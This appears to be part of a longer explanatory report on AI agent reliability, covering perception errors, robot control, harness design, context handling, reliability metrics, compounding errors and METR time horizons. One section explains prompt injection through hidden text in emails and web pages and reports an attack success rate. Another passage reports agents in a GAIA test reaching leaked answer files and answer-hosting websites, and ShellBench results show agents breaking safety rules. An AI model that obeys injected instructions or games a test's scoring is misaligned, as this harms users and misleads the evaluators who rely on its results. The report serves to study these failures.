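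An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Errors about a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and counting errors for 23%. A second AI judge put the share of perception errors at 72%, though no human annotators validated the labels. In about 40% of the failed cases the judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An agent that made an error of that size on a web page could select the booking one row below the right one.

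The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions. Images accompanied 58% of them, so most errors would have involved images even if models found every question equally hard. The six lowest-ranked models also produced about two-thirds of all failures, so the figure reflects their errors more than the leaders'. But when models had to answer every variant correctly every time, all of the top nine also scored lower on the vision questions than on the mathematical and rule-following ones. The gaps ranged from 8 points (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 28 points (Gemini 4 Carbon).

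People showed the opposite pattern on a larger set of candidate questions, with their highest accuracy on vision (84%) and their lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). Someone who watches an agent solve a hard problem may therefore wrongly assume it can also see which box is ticked.

Longer reasoning does little to fix a misread image. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. An agent can also use tools to crop or enlarge an image, but this has limits too. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images using code and image-inspection tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1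 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls.

Asking a second model to check an image may help less than expected. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual questions and attributed 53% to perception. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason.

### Camera images and robots

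A camera image does not come with page code or an accessibility tree. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models move a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. After each movement, the model received images and force readings from the gripper, but never the coordinates of the objects. No model completed more than 5.5% of the tasks this way. Models did far better when they supervised a separate neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

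More recent models can do some physical tasks without such a network for the arms and hands. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The scores depend on both perception and movement, so the laundry failures may not be failures of perception.

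The Decoder describes an experiment in which adding raw camera images to the context of an agent controlling a robot made its results worse. The agent did better when a separate model described the scene in text and reported what had changed after each step. The researchers suspect that models get little training in reasoning about code and a robot's movements together.

Feedback on the robot's own movements also matters. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on the RoboColiseum benchmark, describes tests that removed one kind of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had deviated from the command, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

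### Interfaces designed for models

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) showed in *SWE-agent* how much an agent's performance can depend on the way its environment is presented. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 software bugs to fix. It fixed 11.0% of them with an ordinary command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models. The new interface had simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. It displayed the changed lines after each edit and rejected edits that introduced certain errors. When a command produced no output, it displayed a message that the command had run successfully.

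The researchers then changed parts of the interface separately:

| Part | SWE-agent's design (18.0% fixed) | Alternative | Fixed with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A short list of matches | One match at a time | 12.0% |
| Search | A short list of matches | No search command | 15.7% |
| File viewer | 100 lines at a time | The whole file | 12.7% |
| Editing | A command that edits and checks the result | No editing command | 10.3% |
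| History | Only the last five observations in full | All observations in full | 15.0% |

Showing one match at a time is similar to how search works in many editors made for people. But the model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or context window, and the model did worse than when it had no search command. The smaller differences are less certain, since three percentage points is nine bugs.

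Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, applied similar ideas to 38 newer models. They describe a gap between what a model intends and what the harness does, such as when a model intends to change one line but the harness changes every matching line. They also describe a gap between what happened and what the harness shows the model. Their harness rejects ambiguous edits and, after each successful edit, lists the exact changes. It matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. This shows that a simple harness can work with many models, but it does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

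The best format also varies between models. Line numbers helped most models read a file, but Grok had trouble separating them from the text, so Gupta and colleagues turned them off for that model.

Strong models can manage with a plain interface on some tasks. *RIFT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild interactive simulations, reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 42.49 with only a command line, "without performance collapse". But the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, seems to depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, while MindStudio, a company that sells agent-building software, gives 62.7% for the benchmark's standard harness.

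*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly, and describes interfaces like SWE-agent's as transitional. Under this approach, the airline would offer a cancellation tool so that agents wouldn't have to find a button behind a cookie notice.

### Cut, outdated and summarised observations

An observation can be incomplete even when its format is correct. If a tool returns a customer's bookings in date order and the harness keeps only the first part, the agent may see one Friday flight when there are two. Gupta and colleagues' harness removes the middle of long outputs, because the end often contains test results or a summary of errors. This suits program output better than a list of bookings. Wherever it cuts text, the harness should mark the cut so that the model can request the rest.

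Observations also go out of date. BR52 leaves at 18:40, and its fare is refundable until two hours before departure, at 16:40. If the agent reads the rule at 16:30 and the customer confirms at 16:45, the history still contains an offer of $210 that no longer applies. The agent should check again just before it cancels. For robots, observations go out of date in seconds or less. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the model was working.

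As a run goes on, old observations fill the context window, and the harness has to cut or summarise them. SWE-agent reduced all but the last five observations to a single line each, partly so that the model would not rely on outdated versions of a file. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a more recent experiment by Lewis, who changed only how the harness managed a tight context window. The same model then solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43.

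A summary can also lose a condition that matters later. Suppose the customer wrote, "Cancel the evening flight, but only if I get the money back on my card." If the summary contains only "customer wants BR52 cancelled", the agent may accept the preselected voucher. But an agent that keeps everything can lose track of the goal in a long history, even when the information is still there. Albayaydh and colleagues describe coding agents that reread files and repeated failed calls as conversations grew. They also describe context folding, in which an agent works on a subtask in a separate branch of its history and then replaces that branch with a short summary.

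An agent can keep notes in a file outside the context window and read them when needed. In the humanoid test, each scored attempt started fresh except for the notes and code the model had written during practice. The notes don't have to be ordinary prose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of unfamiliar games. But notes can also be wrong or outdated, and an agent that trusts them without checking will repeat the error in later runs.

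### Long context, long tasks and long-term memory

Developers and researchers often use these three terms loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, separate them by what each one describes:

| Term | What it describes | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | How much a model can take into account at once | The model reads forty pages of fare rules in one prompt |
| Long task | How many actions a task requires | The agent refunds 300 passengers one by one |
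| Long-term memory | Whether a system keeps information for later steps or sessions | The agent knows next month that this customer prefers card refunds |

An agent can have a large context window, memory across conversations, or the ability to finish long tasks without having the other two. It could refund 300 passengers with a small context window if the harness kept a list of who had been paid. A model with a very large window still starts a new conversation from nothing if the system saves nothing from the last one. An agent that remembers a customer's preferences may never do a task longer than a single cancellation.

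### Instructions and data in the same channel

The context window contains the airline's instructions, the customer's request and the text of any web page the agent has opened. The harness marks where each part comes from, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. But the model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, so text from a web page can still affect the next action as an instruction would.

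An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This method is known as prompt injection. Whether the agent receives the hidden text depends on the format of the observation. Text in the same colour as its background is invisible to a person and in a screenshot, but it appears in the page's code. Using screenshots does not prevent prompt injection, because a model can also read instructions in an image.

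Database software partly solves a similar problem by having the program send commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models don't separate the two as strictly. An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page, because it needs some of them to do its job. For example, if an airline's form says "Enter your booking reference in capitals", the agent should do so. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and it can judge wrongly.

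In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker, which combined and adapted known techniques, succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser with new safeguards. The figure is a year old and applies to one model and one set of attacks. An ordinary run is less likely to be compromised, since most pages contain no attack. But an attacker can put the same text where many agents will read it. At a rate of 1%, an attack that reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 100 times.

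## What it means for an agent to be reliable

An agent's success rate measures its capability, but it doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task again. Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they complete the same task.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose an airline tests two agents on ten kinds of request, and both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 on each kind of request, independently in each run. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, which is refunds for bookings made through a travel agency.

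Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If task t succeeds with probability pₜ and the runs are independent, the averages over T tasks are

pass@k = 1 − (1/T) Σₜ (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = (1/T) Σₜ pₜᵏ

| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
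| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These agents are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between 0.59 and 0.90, closer to 0.90 when its failures are concentrated in a few tasks.

Agent B is usually easier to deploy. Testing each kind of request once shows that it fails on agency bookings, so the airline can send those to its staff and let the agent handle the rest without error. Agent A may pass a test and then give the wrong answer to the next customer with an identical booking. The airline can't send just the risky requests to staff, because every request is equally risky.

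Agent A is better when a program can check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. It can then try again, and it will fail five times in a row only once in 100,000 tasks. Retries don't help agent B, and they don't help either agent when a refund has already gone to the wrong card.

Agent B's advantage depends on whether the airline can recognise agency bookings in advance. Its success rate also depends on the mix of requests. If agency bookings rose to half of the total, agent B's success rate would fall to 50%, while agent A's would stay at 90%.

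τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and shop tasks, brought pass^k into agent testing. A language model plays the customer, with a given history and goal, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. The benchmark then compares the company's database with the correct final state, so an agent gets no credit for merely saying it has paid a refund. According to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, the best early agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in a single run. On the shop tasks, they succeeded in all eight runs less than a quarter of the time.

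### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition does not yet fit LLM agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, for example when an agent pays the right refund but never checks the customer's identity. Users can ask for almost anything, so there is no fixed set of requests over which to calculate a failure rate. The surrounding software and data also keep changing.

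They therefore looked at what aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and process control measure in practice, and found four recurring concerns:

- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how severe the consequences are.

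The framework covers ordinary variation and accidental faults. It excludes deliberate attacks, as well as server downtime, which depends on the hosting rather than the agent's behaviour.

### The twelve metrics

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four of them measure consistency. Outcome consistency uses p̂ₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeeded:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

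A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, even if every run fails. With five runs, one run that ends differently lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-to-two split lowers it to 0.04. Agent B would score 1 and agent A about 0.71. The original formula mistakenly scored a task 0 unless every run ended the same way, so outcome-consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

Two metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. Distributional trajectory consistency compares how often each type of action occurs. Sequential trajectory consistency compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent takes four actions to cancel a flight, and reads the booking before the fare rules in one run but after them in the next. The action frequencies are identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes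 two edits, so sequential consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary. The score is exp(−CV), where CV is each resource's standard deviation divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is 0.61.

Robustness has three metrics, all with the same form:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

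Fault robustness measures how well an agent maintains its normal performance when tools time out or return errors. Environment robustness measures this when the format of the data or the tools changes but the content does not, and prompt robustness measures it when the user rephrases a request. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after rephrasing scores 0.9 for prompt robustness (72/80).

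The three predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence cᵢ in run i with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration measures whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. It sorts the N runs into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence c̄ with the success rate ȳ in each bin b, which holds n_b runs:

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

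Discrimination (P_AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination:

P_brier = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time has perfect calibration, a discrimination of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.91. The airline could estimate how many refunds would be wrong, but it wouldn't know which ones to check.

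Safety has two metrics. Compliance (S_comp) is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules. Harm severity (S_harm) looks only at runs with a violation. It gives the worst violation in each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and subtracts the average weight from 1, so a high score means mild violations. Together they give

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

### Why safety is not part of the average

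The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

R = (R_con + R_pred + R_rob) / 3

R_con weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally, R_pred is the Brier score, and R_rob is the mean of the three robustness metrics. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99 on safety, which would raise its average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores on other measures cannot make up for a decline in safety.

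The combined safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs gets the same 0.99 as the one that causes catastrophes, although most airlines would much prefer the first. Compliance and severity are therefore more useful as separate scores. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on outside environments or retain memory.

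### How the researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using one harness for each benchmark. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions with short, checkable answers that an agent has to find by browsing the web, running code or reading files. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The researchers used 165 of the questions, at three levels of difficulty.

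They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys named the wrong passenger and others required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. An agent that correctly refused such a cancellation would have failed the task, and would have looked overconfident if it was sure of its answer.

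| Test | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allows it |
| Rephrasing | Had GPT-4o write five versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and fragments |
| Faults | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a timeout, server error or similar fault |
| Changed environment | Altered names and formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" |
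| Confidence | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run and grade any violations |

The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. One file contained them, a file path revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answers. The final results come from a harness that blocks these routes.

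### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Runs differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. This is partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A model's token scores come from a great many such additions. The provider's hardware may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is processing. This usually doesn't change the output. But if "seven" and "ten" have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that result.

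Agents can magnify the difference, because a different token may mean a different tool call, which returns a different observation and leads to a different next step. The environment can also vary. Websites change between GAIA runs, and τ-bench's simulated customer is itself a language model. The reasoning models in the experiment had no temperature setting, so the researchers left them at their defaults. Rabanser and colleagues warn that running the other models at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature.

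### What the tests found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own website, gives each model's scores averaged over the two benchmarks. These are the lowest, median and highest scores among the 15 models, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Metric | Lowest | Median | Highest | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Trajectory consistency, frequencies | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
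| Trajectory consistency, order | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
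| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Outcome consistency is low even for strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so it got at least two-fifths of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others. Every model was also more consistent in which actions it took than in the order it took them.

Outcome consistency has barely followed accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the group's τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give these figures:

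| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.829 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the most consistent of the three on GAIA because it nearly always fails. The formula for outcome consistency partly guarantees this, since an agent with average accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)². On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency is therefore a fair comparison only between agents of similar accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy.

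The τ-bench differences are also very small. The published percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper describes. For example, 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five.

The models were more robust to faults than to rephrasing, which may be surprising. Rephrasing hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense on τ-bench, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search.

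The good results on faults may be partly due to an easy test. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults would remain after all three retries. If the experiment worked this way, about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the model, not 20%. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.62 for fault robustness on GAIA.

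Calibration has improved most clearly, from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination has not improved as much. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, while discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The newer model estimates its overall success rate more accurately, but its confidence is no more useful for identifying which answers are wrong.

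Newer models also break fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5 scored 0.936 for compliance on this benchmark, consistent with violations in 5 of 78 runs, and 0.400 for harm severity. Its combined safety score is 1 − (1 − 0.936) × (1 − 0.400) = 0.962. The severity ratings come from GPT-4o and may be unreliable.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. How small the improvements look depends somewhat on the scale. From Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, to GPT-5.5, average accuracy rose from 16.7% to 71.1% and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.84. The rise in reliability removed about half of the shortfall from a perfect score, compared with about two-thirds for accuracy. Robustness was already close to its maximum in 2024, so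 it had little room to rise. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that outcome consistency and discrimination have improved little. That evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and other harnesses might give different results.

### Whether reliability is a separate goal

Agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. One objection is that developers only need to make models more capable, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

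The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At an average of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90, but at 99% the range is only 0.95 to 0.99. However, high accuracy on one set of requests doesn't guarantee robustness, because customers may phrase their requests in ways the test didn't include.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone asking for advertising campaign ideas does not want the same list every time. Variation also helps during training, when a model must try different approaches to find better ones. An agent that can reach its goal by several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weight given to each metric or leave out metrics that do not suit their purpose.

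This reply makes the overall score less useful, since two companies could reasonably rank the same agents differently. An airline needs its agent to give the same refund for the same booking, but may not care whether the agent reads the booking or the fare rules first. The order may matter if auditors have to review each case. For choosing an agent, the separate metrics are a better guide than the average.

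### Repeated runs with newer models

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, which supplies data for training and testing AI, ran 18 models five times each on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort had the highest pass^5, at 52%. Other GPT and Claude models followed in the high 40s, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, reached 33%. Most of the rest were in the teens or below.

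Toloka reports that no model scored above 70% by any scoring method. If those methods include the success rate on a single run, GPT-5.5 resembles agent B more than agent A. An agent that solved every task 70% of the time would have a pass^5 of only 17%, so most of GPT-5.5's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

A newer model can also be less reliable than its predecessor. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same visible settings, in its pass rate and over repeated runs. Toloka tested the models at different times, so changes on the provider's side could have caused some of the difference.

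ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests more recent models. The OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness is one of the five tested, built it with several partners. Its 100 everyday tasks are based on more than 10 million user requests (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026, *ShellBench*). They include reconciling expenses and booking venues, in workspaces with outdated records and sometimes planted malicious instructions (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). Testing twelve models with five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort took 53,100 runs, or about three runs of each task per combination.

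GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated token cost. The choice of harness made little difference: averages ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. These single-run success rates don't measure reliability. An agent that averages 62.5% could succeed three times out of three on anywhere from 24% to 62.5% of the tasks.

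ShellBench also shows why a correct result is not enough. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about 10%. Faisal reports that 15.7% of all runs failed at least one safety check. If each of the 2,589 failures is a separate run, about 21% of incorrect runs also failed a safety check, roughly twice the rate for correct runs. An airline that checked only whether customers got the right refund would still miss many violations.

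### How reliable an agent needs to be

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They attribute the wide use of coding assistants partly to programmers being able to review the code first.

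Suppose an airline's agent prepares 1,000 refunds a day and gets 10% of them wrong. If it pays them without review, 100 customers a day receive the wrong amount. If staff must approve each refund and they catch 90% of the errors, that number falls to 10. The airline saves work only if checking a refund takes less time than preparing one. The staff also have to notice errors that look plausible, such as a refund of $240 instead of $210.

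Industries that automate dangerous processes set much stricter limits:

| Setting | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Aviation | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |
| Process control, strictest level (SIL 4) | A dangerous failure less than once in 100,000, according to Rabanser and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | A rule violation in about 1 of 16 runs |
| All agents on ShellBench | A failed safety check in about 1 of 6 runs |

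The international standard behind SIL 4 is slightly looser for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, with a range from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. The rows in the table are not directly comparable, since some rates are per flight hour and others per customer request. Most of the agents' violations would also not be catastrophic, so an airline's refunds don't need to be as reliable as its aircraft.

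Agent benchmarks are also too small to show that an agent meets such limits. If n independent runs contain no dangerous failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 78 runs, that is about 4%. Even 53,100 such runs would only show a rate below about 1 in 17,700, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs. The result would apply only to requests and conditions like those in the test, which is why safety standards require developers to state the operating conditions.

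Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to regular use. The airline could set different minimums for each task. They could be modest for an agent that drafts replies about baggage for staff to approve. An agent that pays refunds unattended would need much higher scores, or a limit on the amount it can pay.

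## How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most tasks of a hundred steps if one wrong step spoils the task. Short tests can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it is on long tasks.

### The compounding argument

The argument has five premises:

1. A task takes n steps.
2. Every step must succeed for the task to succeed.
3. Each step succeeds with the same probability p.
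4. The steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of another.
5. The agent does not repair its errors.

It follows that

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The fourth premise can be weakened. If p is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, the probabilities multiply by the definition of conditional probability, even if the steps are not independent. The argument then only requires p to stay the same throughout the task.

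The second premise depends on what counts as one task. At 99% per step, an agent has a 94% chance of getting through the six-step cancellation of flight BR52. If it pays the 300 storm refunds with 600 tool calls, its chance of making every call correctly is 0.2%. But a wrong payment to one passenger does not affect the others, so it makes more sense to treat the refunds as 300 tasks of two steps each. The airline would expect about six passengers to have a problem. Repairing a large program is better treated as one task, because each change builds on the ones before it.

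In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of the argument about the tokens of a single answer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 270 tokens would be correct 76% of the time. LeCun concluded that models which write one token after another could not be made reliable without a major redesign. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions about the steps of a task, but only as an illustration, since its experiments contradict the assumption of a constant error rate.

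### The longest task an agent can do

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a required success rate s:

pⁿ ≥ s

n ln p ≥ ln s

n ≤ ln s / ln p

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln p is negative. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the limit is 68.97, so the longest task is 68 steps. For a small error rate e = 1 − p, ln p is nearly −e, which gives n ≈ −ln(s) / e. Halving a small error rate therefore roughly doubles the longest task the agent can do.

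| Error rate per step | Longest task at 50% success | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.5% | 138 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 276 | 42 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 692 | 105 | 10 |

Sinha and colleagues use this result to argue against the pessimistic view. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete, and raising it to 99.75% doubles that length again. On a benchmark of single steps, the first gain looks minor and the second looks even smaller. If an agent's economic value depends on how long a task it can finish, as people's pay often depends on hours worked, progress can appear to slow on short benchmarks while the value of the models is still growing fast.

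LeCun's pessimistic argument uses the same equation as the optimistic one from Sinha and colleagues, but he held the error rate fixed and made the answer longer, whereas they hold the required success rate fixed and let the error rate fall. Which better describes agents depends on whether developers can keep halving the error rate and how quickly users move to longer tasks. The equation can't be used to predict either, but it does show that high reliability requires a much lower error rate. An agent that completes 68-step tasks half the time would need an error rate about 70 times lower to complete them 99% of the time.

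### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent might pay the storm refunds with 600 tool calls and another with a single script. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

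According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Because these people are new to the project, METR compares a two-hour task with two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

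The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that earned a pass by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's first figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8.

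An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between the airline's agent A, whose failures are random, and agent B, whose failures are all of one kind.

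The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

### The latest horizons

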